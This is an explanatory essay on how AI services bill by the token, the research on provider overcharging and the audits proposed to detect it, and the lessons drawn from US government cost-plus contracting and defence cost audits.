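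*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) presents a version for buyers with a long stream of similar questions. The platform learns each provider's quality from graded answers, excludes those below the buyer's standard, and gradually sends nearly all the work to the cheapest remaining provider. The price settles at the average cost of the second-cheapest. In simulations of 70,000 questions, the cheapest provider's margin over its own cost was 10% on science questions, where the second-cheapest cost almost as little, and 71% on school mathematics, where it cost much more. The buyer paid 12% less than the cheapest provider's list price for science and 37% more for mathematics.

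Those margins come from the auction and don't measure what providers earn today. Rontogiannis and colleagues didn't know the real costs, so they assumed they were the list price divided by 1.25. Both auctions also need a reliable way to grade the answers, and providers could collude on their bids.

### How far a provider could go

A provider could also secretly lengthen answers. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (September 2026), Leilei Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this would work and whether a customer could detect it. In their scenario, the provider runs the advertised model and counts every token honestly, but alters the request, its instructions or the model itself to make the answers longer.

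Five methods of padding answers were tested on four open-weight models with 500 science questions. Every method made the average answer at least 10.2 times as long on every model, which would raise the charge for output by the same factor. Accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6, acting as judge, rated 97% of the answers from two of the methods as natural, compared with 98.5% of unaltered answers. It rated only 25% of the answers as natural for the method that added the most text. The questions were short and left plenty of room for padding, so a tenfold increase would probably be harder to hide in a long software repair.

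To run the audit, the customer sends each question twice, in separate requests, and asks for a longer answer in one of them. An honest service should write much more when asked to. A service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them, so a small difference is suspicious. The basic audit uses 20 questions (40 requests) and needs no access to the provider's systems.

The audit scored 85.1%. This is the chance of an alarm averaged over every share of requests the provider might lengthen, from none to all, so it is not a simple detection rate. Two alternative audits scored 71.7% and 66.7%. False alarms averaged below 2% but reached 7.3% for one model given an ordinary instruction to be helpful. With 50 questions, the audit's score rose to 94.4%.

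Leilei Chen and colleagues then audited 15 live services that offered GPT models, and the audit flagged seven. The study shows that covert lengthening is feasible and cheap, but the researchers say the audit is not conclusive evidence that any provider lengthens answers deliberately, because they could not see how the services were set up. Six of the seven only just qualified, scoring exactly at the threshold. All four services selling the older GPT-4o mini passed, and every flagged service sold a newer model, so the audit may be picking up a difference between models. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because it flagged four sellers of GPT-5.4 mini and cleared a fifth.

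### What keeps length down

Competition has sharply reduced the price of a token. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), reasoning models at one point cost 83 times as much per token as ordinary models. Within two quarters the ratio fell to 0.51, largely because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Competition probably does less to limit the number of tokens a service uses. A buyer can compare two list prices in a minute, but comparing token use means running the same work on both services. Even so, a buyer can leave because the total bill is too large, without knowing what caused it.

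Extra tokens also take time to generate. Sun and colleagues valued waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and found that, for GPT-5.6 Terra on one set of tasks, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared. This assumes someone waits idly, so it overstates the cost of an agent working overnight. A slow agent is a serious problem when a customer is waiting on the phone, and a seller that pads the agent's reasoning risks losing the account.

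When a provider's machines are at full capacity, it may have no incentive to generate unnecessary tokens, because each one takes the place of a token it could have sold to another customer at the same price. The incentive is strongest when machines would otherwise be idle.

Buyers can protect themselves with effort settings if they can check the result. Sun and colleagues tested a rule that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if the result fails a check. Compared with always using the highest effort, this reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's costs on a set of computer tasks by 17.4% and raised its success rate from 83.0% to 88.6%. The saving is more impressive than the higher success rate, which is unsurprising because the rule allows a second attempt. For four of the eight models, though, the retries made those tasks more expensive overall.

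A buyer can cap spending without checking anything, but Leilei Chen and colleagues point out that a cap limits the charge without showing whether the provider inflated it. A cap can also stop an agent just before it finishes, so that the buyer pays but gets no result.

Finally, developers put considerable work into reducing token use. Sun and colleagues describe how the training of Kimi K3 penalises runs that exceed a token budget, while the training of another open-weight model, Inkling, applies a penalty for every token. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones from companies such as OpenAI. If token revenue were the main cause of long reasoning, closed models would be more likely to use more tokens, because other companies can host an open-weight model and keep the revenue. But closed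 developers also sell subscriptions, under which extra tokens add costs without adding revenue, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of payment per token.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

Even with an honest seller, a lower price per token may not mean a lower bill. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Lingjiao Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price produced the higher bill. Moon reports that a later version, with 336 comparisons, put the figure at about a third. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more over all the tasks. On one competition problem that both solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Leaving out the cost of reasoning tokens removed 70% of the reversals.

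A small model's price per token can be especially misleading. *OckBench* (2025) found that a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) used an average of 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while a version with 397 billion parameters used an average of 26,200 and got 67.5% right.

The cost of the same material also depends on the model's tokenizer. In *Stop comparing price per million tokens*, a blog post from the maker of an open-source tool that tracks token use and cost, Bianconi ran the same material through the providers' own token counters. The count for Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.57 times that for GPT-5.4 on ordinary text and 2.65 times on tool descriptions, which agents need in order to use their tools. Claude's list price per token was also twice as high, so the same tool descriptions cost 5.3 times as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 15% cheaper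 than GPT-5.4 for text but 46% more expensive for tool descriptions.

Cutting tokens does not always lower the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the text returned by an agent's tools. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to find what was missing. The bill also depends on the kind of token. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that, at low effort and Kimi K3's prices, output made up only 3.6% of an agent's tokens but 53.6% of its cost.

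A more useful figure for comparing services is the cost of a success:

cost per success = average cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

In Moon's test on competition mathematics, GPT-5.6 Terra cost 2.3 cents per attempt and solved 28 of 30 problems, or 2.5 cents per correct answer. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents each. Cost per correct answer leaves out the harm done by wrong answers. At these success rates, Fable would become cheaper once each error cost the buyer more than about $2.90. Thirty problems are too few to set that threshold precisely, and a buyer would need to repeat the comparison on its own work.

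## Hidden tokens and disputed counts

Comparing prices only works if the billed token count is right, and buyers have few ways to check it, even when they can see the whole output.

### One text, several counts

A tokenizer's vocabulary contains long pieces, short pieces and single characters, so different sequences of tokens can spell the same word. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The customer sees only the word, so the provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

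A buyer can run a public tokenizer over the text to count the tokens in its standard split, and a bill far above that count would be suspicious. A small excess proves little, because models sometimes generate unusual splits. The provider may also have published a different tokenizer from the one its model uses.

Hidden reasoning is even harder to check. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, reproduce a usage record from OpenAI's o4-mini, which used 2,950 output tokens on one problem. The visible answer took up 326 of them, and the other 2,624 were reasoning. The customer's only evidence for the reasoning count was the record itself.

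### Why providers hide the reasoning

Providers have reasons to hide a model's raw reasoning that have nothing to do with billing, so hidden reasoning is not in itself a sign of overcharging. Raw reasoning is long and full of false starts, which may confuse customers. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Guoheng Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also notes that competitors could use it to copy a provider's methods, and that people trying to get round a model's safety rules could study it. Hiding it also lets the provider change the system behind the service without changing what customers see. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that reasoning can leak private information.

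In 2025 OpenAI and Google offered customers summaries of their models' reasoning, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 returned the full reasoning in encrypted form. A summary shows roughly what the model considered, but one page of reasoning can have the same summary as ten. The buyer cannot read the encrypted version, though an auditor with the key could in principle count its tokens.

An agent service may have several models passing messages to one another and calling tools, and the buyer may see only the result and the total.

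### What a longer count earns

Artola Velasco and colleagues write the provider's profit on an answer as

profit = price × tokens reported − cost × tokens generated − cost of preparing the report

Reporting more tokens than it generated raises a provider's revenue without raising its costs. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $8 generating them. If it reports 1.1 million tokens for every million it generates, the buyer pays 10% more, but the provider's profit rises by half, from $2 to $3 per million tokens generated.

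Competition may strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. A provider that charges half its rival's price per token and reports twice as many tokens earns the same per answer but looks cheaper to anyone comparing list prices.

One remedy is to make the provider disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. Many services use top-p sampling, in which the model chooses from the smallest group of most likely next tokens whose combined probability reaches p, such as 95%. If the bill includes a token from outside that group, the model could not have generated it, and the customer has grounds for a complaint. A dishonest provider would therefore look for the way to split the text into the most tokens while keeping each one within that group.

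Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They show how to turn a problem already known to be hard, finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, into a token-splitting problem. A fast way to find the longest split would therefore also find the route quickly.

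But the provider can profit from any longer split, even if it isn't the longest. The researchers wrote a program that splits some of the tokens, checks whether the result is plausible and reports the true count if it isn't. In tests on a small Llama model's answers to 600 prompts, it overcharged by up to 11.2% when p was 0.99, by 1.8% at 0.95 and by 0.28% at 0.90. A lower p leaves fewer plausible tokens and so less room to cheat. The extra revenue more than covered the cost of computing the check over a wide range of profit margins.

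These overcharges depended on a high temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The researchers used 1.3, which suits creative writing better than processing refunds. But overcharges can exceed 11.2%. When Leilei Chen and colleagues tried this kind of misreporting on four larger models, as a comparison for their own ways of padding answers, the reported counts were 1.3 to 1.5 times the true ones. A provider that discloses no probabilities also doesn't have to keep its splits plausible.

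### Charging by the character

Charging differently could remove the provider's reason to misreport. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens have different prices, the provider gains by reporting the more expensive split whenever the model generates the cheaper one. To prevent this, every split of a text must cost the same, including the split into single characters. If the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, each token must therefore cost as much as the characters in it. If all characters also cost the same, the buyer pays a fixed rate per character.

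Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest setting the rate like this:

price per character = price per token × average number of tokens per character

If tokens cost $10 per million and the average character takes up a quarter of a token, the equivalent rate is $2.50 per million characters. Under per-character pricing, "Damascus" costs the same whether the provider reports two tokens or eight. A new tokenizer that splits the same text into 30% more tokens, as Anthropic's does, would no longer raise the bill.

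The provider's average margin stays about the same, but its margin on individual answers varies. If a million tokens cost the provider $8, average text, at 0.25 tokens per character, costs it $2 per million characters, leaving a profit of 50 cents. Text that needs 0.4 tokens per character costs $3.20, a loss of 70 cents. In the researchers' simulation with the small Llama model, a provider with a 20% margin made money on 92.4% of answers. The loss-making answers tended to be in languages other than English, because the tokenizer splits text in those languages into smaller pieces.

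A provider might respond by serving those languages less well. The proof allows different prices for different characters, so the provider could charge more for Chinese or Arabic script, but that would not help with a language that uses the same letters as English. The provider could also develop a tokenizer that needs fewer tokens for the same text, which would reduce its costs without changing the customer's bill.

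Paying per character still rewards longer answers, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. And because buyers can't see hidden reasoning, a provider could misstate its character count as easily as its token count. Paying per character therefore solves the problem only for visible text, which is usually the smaller part of the bill.

### Three proposed audits

*CoIn* (Guoheng Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit of hidden reasoning that begins with a cryptographic commitment. The provider computes a numerical fingerprint for every reasoning token, combines the fingerprints in a hash tree to produce one short code, and gives the code to an independent auditor. If the provider later adds, removes or changes a fingerprint, the code no longer matches. The buyer picks some of the tokens at random, the provider reveals their fingerprints, and the auditor checks that they belong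 to the tree.

The commitment alone would not stop a provider from including filler in the list. CoIn therefore also uses small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit the passage around them and whether the passage is relevant to the answer. It detected up to 94.7% of inflated bills when there were three fake tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake.

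CoIn can also flag an honest provider, because real reasoning contains dead ends that can look irrelevant to the answer. The network that checks relevance wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine passages. A provider that fails the full audit has to show the buyer the reasoning it wanted to keep secret, which gives providers a reason not to take part.

PALACE, a system from Wang and colleagues, requires less from the provider. It uses a language model to predict, from the question and answer, how many reasoning tokens were used to produce the answer. The auditor becomes suspicious when the billed count is far from the prediction. The provider has to release sample questions, with their reasoning and answers, for training the model, but it reveals nothing about the job under audit.

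PALACE's predictions are rough. One version came within 33% of the true length for 88% of general questions but only 58% of programming questions. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel over many questions, so the same version's total was off by 5% on general questions and 17% on medical ones. PALACE could therefore detect a doubled bill but would probably miss a steady overcharge of a few per cent.

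Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose a statistical test for text the auditor can see. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities, and uses them to estimate how many tokens the model would take, on average, to write that text. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + weight × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

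The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the provider overcounts. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the auditor flags a provider whose score passes 20. The researchers used a weight of 0.07 for a Llama model. At that weight, one extra token in every answer would multiply the score by 1.07 each time and push it past 20 after 45 answers. Three extra tokens per answer would push it past 20 after 16 answers.

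Real counts vary more than this, but in experiments with simulated providers, the test caught every dishonest one within about 70 answers and flagged none of the honest ones in 150 audits of each. A real provider would have to give the auditor access to its model, unless the model is open-weight. The researchers note that the EU's AI Act already lets authorities see the source code of some high-risk systems, though the Act mainly concerns safety and fundamental rights, not billing.

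### Inflation the audits missed

In May 2026 Hoque and colleagues tested all three audits against a simulated provider that tried to evade them. The provider inflated the hidden token count by 1,469% on average without CoIn detecting it, enough to turn a $100 charge for reasoning into $1,569. It also raised PALACE's predicted length by 247%, so a bill inflated to match would have looked normal. The statistical test missed an overcharge of 50.85% across 1,000 answers.

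| Audit | What the provider supplies | Result in the original tests | Inflation possible in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Fingerprints of the hidden reasoning | Detected up to 94.7% of heavily inflated bills | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Sample reasoning for training | Came within 33% of the true length for 58–88% of questions | 247% |
| Statistical test | Full text, token counts and model access | Detected every dishonest provider within about 70 answers | 50.85% |

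Hoque and colleagues blame a weakness that the three audits share. Each relies on evidence from the company being audited and checks for something that normally accompanies an honest count, such as relevant reasoning or a typical length. None confirms that the model generated the counted tokens for that request.

The results are worst for hidden reasoning. A buyer with the full text and the right tokenizer would probably notice a bill 50% above the standard count, even if the statistical test did not detect it. CoIn worked better when the auditor waited until the provider had committed itself before choosing the network that judges relevance. The share of fabricated passages that passed then fell from 73% to at most 28%. The evaluation covers only these three designs, so it does not rule out a better one.

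### Evidence from outside the provider's control

A stronger audit would count tokens where the model runs. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can sign a record of what it processed, and the computer's owner cannot alter that record unnoticed. It could reliably count the tokens in a visible answer. For hidden reasoning, Hoque and colleagues point out that counting is not enough, because a provider could feed in text that the model never generated. The signed record would have to cover the model's computation as well. Buyers would also have to trust the hardware maker.

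*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system the researchers built for jobs that pass through several companies. An agent may send its requests to a broker, which chooses a provider and forwards them. Suppose the agent makes two calls, and the broker bills the first one twice and leaves out the second. The bill shows two calls, each with a genuine receipt from the provider, and the sum is correct. If the first call was more expensive, the buyer still overpays.

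The TokenProv system has each company sign a record when it hands over a call. The auditor then matches every call the provider accepted with exactly one receipt. In a test using signed receipts, signing and checking took 54–66 milliseconds per request and barely affected how many requests the service could handle. Signed receipts prove who reported a count, but not that the count is right. Proving that requires a trusted execution environment or a mathematical proof of the computation. The provider can wait to produce the mathematical proof until someone asks for an audit, which cut the waiting time from 1.2 seconds to less than 0.01 seconds in a test with eight calls. The system only works if the companies involved agree to adopt it.

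### Overcharges on real bills

According to Outlook Business, which cites a report by The Information, the auditing company Vaudit examined $34 million of AI invoices from 60 companies between March and June 2026 and estimated that $1.7 million, or 5%, was overcharged. Most of the problems involved Anthropic's Claude Code, and some involved OpenAI. The providers denied any systemic error but repaid about 80% of the disputed fees.

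Vaudit takes 30% of the money it recovers, so it has a reason to look hard for overcharges and count doubtful cases as errors. Its clients may also have hired it because they already suspected a problem. The repayments suggest that many of the errors were real, although a provider may refund a doubtful charge to keep a large customer.

Some known billing errors did not involve counting tokens. Suzu Labs' *When AI Billing Breaks Trust* (2026) describes complaints from Claude Code subscribers who had to pay the separate rate for extra usage while they still had usage left in their plans. The tokens may have been counted correctly but charged to the wrong account. In *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, a customer reports that Google acknowledged a bug that caused overcharging from April 7 to 14, and that it credited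 the money back.

Gateways, which resell many companies' models through one account, can also introduce billing errors. Leilei Chen and colleagues cite audits that found gateway charges differing from the expected amount by up to 62.8%. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists three possible causes: a wrong token count, mishandled cached tokens, and a charge that doesn't follow from the published prices.

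Mishandled caching can be expensive even when every token is real. Suppose 30,000 of the 40,000 input tokens in a refund are cached, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual $2 per million. The input should then cost 2.6 cents, but a gateway that ignores the discount will charge 8 cents.

None of this shows that a provider has deliberately overstated its token counts. There is better evidence of resellers lying about which model they run, and Leilei Chen and colleagues also cite that evidence. A well-known provider would risk its reputation by falsifying counts, and it can raise its prices openly instead. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that carmakers falsified emissions data despite the risk to their reputations, and that many small AI providers have less reputation to lose.

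An investigator would need the provider's internal records to tell fraud from error, or at least a pattern, such as mistakes that nearly always favour the seller. We can't tell from Vaudit's $1.7 million whether such a pattern exists, because Vaudit earns its fee from recovered overcharges and has no reason to look for undercharges.

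## Cost-plus contracts: inflated costs and the burden of auditing

Governments often paid a supplier's costs plus a fee, so they had to check suppliers' bills long before anyone sold AI tokens. Under such a cost-plus contract, the supplier's incentive to spend depends on how the contract sets the fee.

Suppose a job should cost $100. One contract adds a fee of 10% of the actual cost, and another adds a fixed fee of $10. The cost then grows to $150.

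| | Cost | Fee | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage fee, as planned | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| Percentage fee, after the overrun | $150 | $15 | $165 |
| Fixed fee, as planned | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| Fixed fee, after the overrun | $150 | $10 | $160 |

The buyer pays for the whole overrun under both contracts. The bills differ by only $5, but under the percentage fee the seller earns that $5 by overrunning. Under the fixed fee, the seller earns the same $10 for more work, and it loses money if its staff could have started another job sooner. But the seller still gains nothing directly by bringing the cost down to $90. *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War*, a law journal article from the Second World War, says that a percentage fee induces waste and that a fixed fee gives the seller no incentive to reduce costs.

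### How the United States came to ban the percentage fee

Percentage fees were common in the American building trade by the late nineteenth century, according to *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts* (Roser, 1984). The federal government adopted them widely in the First World War, when it needed new kinds of aircraft, guns and ships quickly. Many companies refused to offer a fixed price for work they had never done, and those that did often added large sums for unforeseen problems. A percentage fee let companies start work before the plans were finished.

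Production and costs both rose quickly. In July 1917 a conference of government departments warned that the fee strongly tempted contractors to inflate their own costs and their subcontractors', and that checking those costs was "difficult and burdensome". Congress banned percentage fees for government housing contracts in May 1918.

Roser reports that officials suspected many contractors of driving up costs on purpose, but suspicion is weaker evidence than a measurement. Wages and material prices were also volatile during the war, so the fee cannot explain all of the increase.

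As the next war approached, Congress acted again. The Act of July 2, 1940, which the U.S. Supreme Court quotes in *Muschany v. United States* (1945), prohibited fees set as a percentage of cost in the War Department contracts it covered but expressly allowed a fixed fee on top of cost. The prohibition now applies generally, to defence contracts under *10 U.S.C. § 3322* and to civilian agencies' contracts under *41 U.S.C. § 3905*.

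Both laws also cap the fixed fee. For research work, it may not exceed 15% of the estimated cost, and civilian agencies may pay at most 10% for most other work. The estimate comes before the work, so later spending cannot raise the fee, but a seller can still gain by inflating the estimate.

For military construction and military family housing, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars every form of cost-plus contract, even in wartime.

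### Which form a token price resembles

The legal definition of the banned contract comes from a dispute over land in Missouri. In 1940 the War Department hired an agent, R. Newton McDowell, to obtain options on the land for an ordnance plant. His commission was 5% of the sale price, so he earned more when the government paid more. One option was for $4,500, while the government's witnesses later valued the land at an average of $1,972. The Supreme Court still held that the landowners' contracts were lawful, because they stated a price. It defined the banned system as one in which the government must pay costs that are undetermined when it signs, plus a percentage of those costs.

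Roser gives the four-part test that government lawyers later drew from that definition. A contract is banned if the seller receives a percentage set in advance, the percentage applies to actual costs, nobody knows the total payment at signing, and the payment rises with costs.

A price per token clearly meets the last two conditions. It probably fails the first two as a matter of law, because the provider charges a set rate for each token instead of a percentage of its costs. But if the provider's margin per token is constant, the effect on profit is the same. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $8 generating them. Its profit is $20 on a job that takes 10 million tokens, and $30 if the job grows to 15 million. A fee of 25% of cost would produce the same profits, while a fixed fee would have left the profit at $20.

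A provider paid per token has a reason to make each token more cheaply, because it keeps the saving, whereas a contractor paid a percentage fee would lose profit by cutting its costs. In this respect the token price is closer to a unit-price contract, which sets a rate for each unit of work, with quantities estimated in advance and the bill corrected when the work is done. *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs* (Makovšek and Bridge, 2021) traces such contracts back to fourteenth-century Girona, in Spain, and reports that they still dominate American highway building. A road builder paid per cubic metre of earth profits from digging cheaply and also from digging too much. The buyer's engineer can detect the excess by comparing the hole with the drawings, but a buyer of tokens has no similar plan showing how many tokens an agent should use to process a refund.

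A company that resold another provider's tokens at cost plus 10% would meet all four conditions. Roser describes a similar New York case from 1894, in which the court allowed a builder to add 10% to its subcontractors' charges as well as to its own labour and materials. Each company in such a chain earns more when the one below it charges more, so the reseller has little reason to look for a model that uses fewer tokens.

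### What the overruns show

Critics of cost-plus often point to American weapons programmes. *Unintended Consequences of Advocating Use of Fixed-Price Contracts in Defense Acquisition Practice* (Wang and San Miguel, 2011) cites a government study that found large overruns in about 70% of 96 major programmes. The total was more than $295 billion, or 26%. That figure doesn't show how much costs would have grown under another kind of contract.

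Buyers choose cost-plus contracts for the jobs most likely to overrun. *Product Characteristics, Market Conditions and Contract Type* (Brown, Kim and Roberts, 2015) examined more than 2,000 Defense Department contracts from the 2004 to 2008 fiscal years, covering 29 kinds of product, from laundry services to guided missiles. The department was more likely to repay costs when a product was hard to specify or produce, and more likely to use a fixed price in a competitive market. Federal rules encourage both choices, and the study found that officials followed the rules.

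A raw comparison can therefore make cost-plus look harmful even if the contract type has no effect on overruns. Suppose hard jobs overrun by 30% and easy ones by 5%, whatever the contract. If 80% of the cost-plus jobs are hard but only 20% of the fixed-price jobs are, the average overruns will be 25% and 10%, and the difference will come entirely from the mix of jobs.

Overruns are also a poor measure of what the buyer pays. A supplier that bears the risk of a fixed price will include an allowance for it. Suppose a cost-plus job is estimated at $100 and ends up costing $126, while a cautious supplier would have done it for a fixed $140. The cost-plus job has a 26% overrun and the fixed-price job has none, but the buyer pays $14 more for the fixed-price job. Makovšek and Bridge conclude from their review of infrastructure projects, mostly roads, that contracts demanding high certainty about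 cost and delivery carry a disproportionate premium. They also point out that overruns are easy to measure and embarrassing for officials, while a high initial price is much harder to detect.

Makovšek and Bridge found little data linking the choice of contract to the result, and Brown and colleagues present their study as groundwork for research on outcomes. The incentive to inflate costs under a percentage fee is therefore better established than how much it raised costs.

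Buyers of AI can avoid much of this problem. A shop can give the same hundred refund requests to two services that charge differently, whereas nobody can build the same submarine twice under two contracts. The shop would use test accounts so that no customer receives two refunds. The results would also depend on each service's model and software, so the comparison would show which service to buy more clearly than it would show the effect of the payment rule.

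### What it takes to audit costs

A buyer that agrees to repay costs needs rules about which costs count. GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025), a report from the US Congress's audit office, gives the three tests that defence auditors apply. A cost is allowable if it complies with the contract and the government's cost rules. It is allocable if it belongs to the contract, or is a fair share of an expense that benefits several contracts. It is reasonable if it is no more than a prudent person would pay in a competitive business.

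If an engineer stays in a hotel while repairing an aircraft, the auditor has to check whether the contract covers travel, whether the trip was for that aircraft, and whether a prudent company would have paid that much for the room.

Such questions can be hard to settle, and Roser gives two examples. After the First World War, the government's comptroller refused to repay one contractor for employees who travelled to find workers and hurry deliveries, but the Court of Claims later allowed the expense. The comptroller also refused to pay for a small publication meant to raise workers' morale.

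The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) does most of this auditing for the US military. Before a contract begins, it may examine the contractor's cost estimate and accounting system, since auditors cannot trace a cost through unreliable books. The contractor then submits its actual costs every year. DCAA has 60 days to decide whether the submission is complete enough to audit and a year to finish the audit. It reports any costs it questions to a contracting officer, who decides how much the government will recover.

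DCAA had 3,469 auditors and $709 million in funding in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025). Its *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis* reports that the next year it had similar funding, examined $788.4 billion in costs and produced $5.3 billion in savings. The table separates audits of estimates made before the contract from audits of costs the contractor has already incurred. The table's 2025 amounts come from DCAA, and its 2025 returns come from Reynolds, in *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*.

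| | Estimates, 2024 | Estimates, 2025 | Incurred costs, 2024 | Incurred costs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount examined | $125 billion | $174 billion | $256 billion | $300 billion |
| Amount questioned | $9.3 billion | $10 billion | $0.76 billion | $1 billion |
| Share questioned | 7.4% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Savings per dollar spent on audits | $11.70 | $16.20 | $3.50 | $1.80 |

Auditors save far more by challenging a contractor's estimate than by checking receipts later. This may be partly because contractors who expect the government to cut their estimates have a reason to start high. The savings recorded in a given year also depend on when contracting officers make their decisions, often years after the audit, so a single year's return is only a rough guide.

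Contracting officers decide whether to uphold a challenge to a cost. In 2024, they upheld challenges to 31.4% of the disputed incurred costs they ruled on. Reynolds gives 42.6% for 2025.

The small share of incurred costs that auditors question could mean that contractors rarely overcharge, that they remove doubtful items because they expect an audit, or that auditors miss a lot. Contractors withdrew $4.2 billion from their submissions in 2024, more than five times the amount that auditors formally questioned, which is some evidence of deterrence. But that total includes errors that auditors had already pointed out, and DCAA has an interest in showing that its presence deters overcharging.

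Auditing on this scale has been hard to sustain. GAO reports that by the end of fiscal 2011, DCAA had more than 20,000 unfinished audits of incurred costs. Some of the submissions dated from 1996, and hundreds of billions of dollars remained unsettled. The agency had largely cleared the backlog by the end of fiscal 2018, mainly by auditing fewer submissions. It now audits every high-risk submission above $1 billion each year, but only 0.5% to 10% of low-risk ones below $100 million. Its number of auditors fell from 4,148 in 2018 to 3,504 in 2023.

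The average incurred-cost audit by DCAA's own staff cost $384,731 between 2020 and 2023 and returned $2.38 for every dollar spent. Private accountants charged an average of $45,257 for simpler audits, which returned only 35 cents per dollar. The Defense Department's inspector general examined 16 of the private audits and found that 11 did not fully comply with government standards, though DCAA disputed the criticism of its oversight. The private audits may still have been worthwhile, since DCAA gave the accountants lower-risk work and the return figure leaves out any overcharging the audits deterred.

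The government spends little on auditing in total compared with what it spends on purchases. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) spent $241 million on incurred-cost audits in 2024, about 9 cents for every $100 it examined. That excludes what contractors spent on the audits, which DCAA does not track.

Most buyers of AI spend too little to justify similar auditing. If 5% of a bill is an overcharge, as Vaudit estimated for its clients, an audit costing $384,731 pays for itself only when the bill exceeds $7.7 million. Smaller buyers need automatic checks, or an auditor who spreads the cost over many customers.

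### Why buyers still use cost-plus

Governments keep paying for these audits because a fixed price can be worse when nobody knows exactly what the job involves. A fixed-price supplier can ask for more money every time the buyer changes the design, and by then the buyer is already committed to that supplier. A cost-plus contract lets the buyer make changes halfway through and pay for the extra work without negotiating a new price.

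Wang and San Miguel write that this situation often arises in weapons buying. The technology is uncertain, the military changes its requirements, and the contractor's investments may be useless to any other customer. Often only one supplier can do the work. Single-source contracts rose from 76% of spending on major programmes in 2004 to 87% in 2008. A company asked to take all that risk at a fixed price may refuse or demand a very high price.

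Cost-plus also removes the profit from some kinds of corner-cutting. Suppose a contractor could use steel that is $20 cheaper but rusts sooner. Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps the $20. With a fixed fee on top of cost, the buyer gets the saving and the contractor's profit stays the same. With a percentage fee, the contractor would earn slightly less by choosing the cheaper steel. Brown and colleagues similarly argue that a company forced to build an aerial refuelling tanker under a fixed price might save money by delivering a mediocre aircraft.

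The protection is limited, because a contractor that gains nothing from cutting quality may also gain nothing from improving it. The contractor can still be careless, especially if the buyer has no other supplier. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's home-repair example, the buyer has to rely on the contractor's other reasons to do the job well.

The American ban on all cost-plus contracts for military housing fits this reasoning. Builders know how to build houses and the government can specify them in advance, so the government gives up less flexibility by insisting on a fixed price.

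### What carries over to tokens

Some AI work benefits from the flexibility of per-token billing. A programmer may ask an agent to repair one fault, read the result and then request a different design, all without a new contract. A shop that processes thousands of similar refunds rarely needs to change its request like this. It also doesn't usually depend on one supplier as the military does, so it can switch services when the bills grow too large, unless it has built its systems around a particular agent.

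Tokens are much easier to count than labour and materials. A computer can record each token and the request it belongs to, so nobody has to work out from timesheets which job an hour was spent on. But the failed audits of hidden reasoning showed that an automatic count can be trusted only if the company reporting it can be. A buyer who pays a fixed list price does not need to audit what the provider spends on electricity or chips.

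Auditors will find it hardest to judge whether the token use was reasonable. An invoice can show that an agent read the same file nine times, but not whether a competent agent would have done the same. A defence auditor can look up what other companies pay for hotel rooms, but few buyers know how many tokens other companies' agents use to process a refund.

Unlike defence auditors, buyers of AI can rerun a sample of finished jobs at a lower effort level. If the cheaper runs succeed just as often, the original setting was too high for that kind of work. The buyer would have to repeat each job several times, because token use varies a lot from run to run, and would need a way to tell whether the cheaper results were correct.

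An agent seller that buys its tokens from a model provider could offer the lawful form of cost-plus. It would pass on the provider's invoice and add a fixed fee of, say, 20 cents per refund. If a refund took three times the usual number of tokens, the seller would still earn 20 cents. The buyer could check the seller's token costs against the invoice. Those costs are harder to check when the seller runs its own model, because they are internal.

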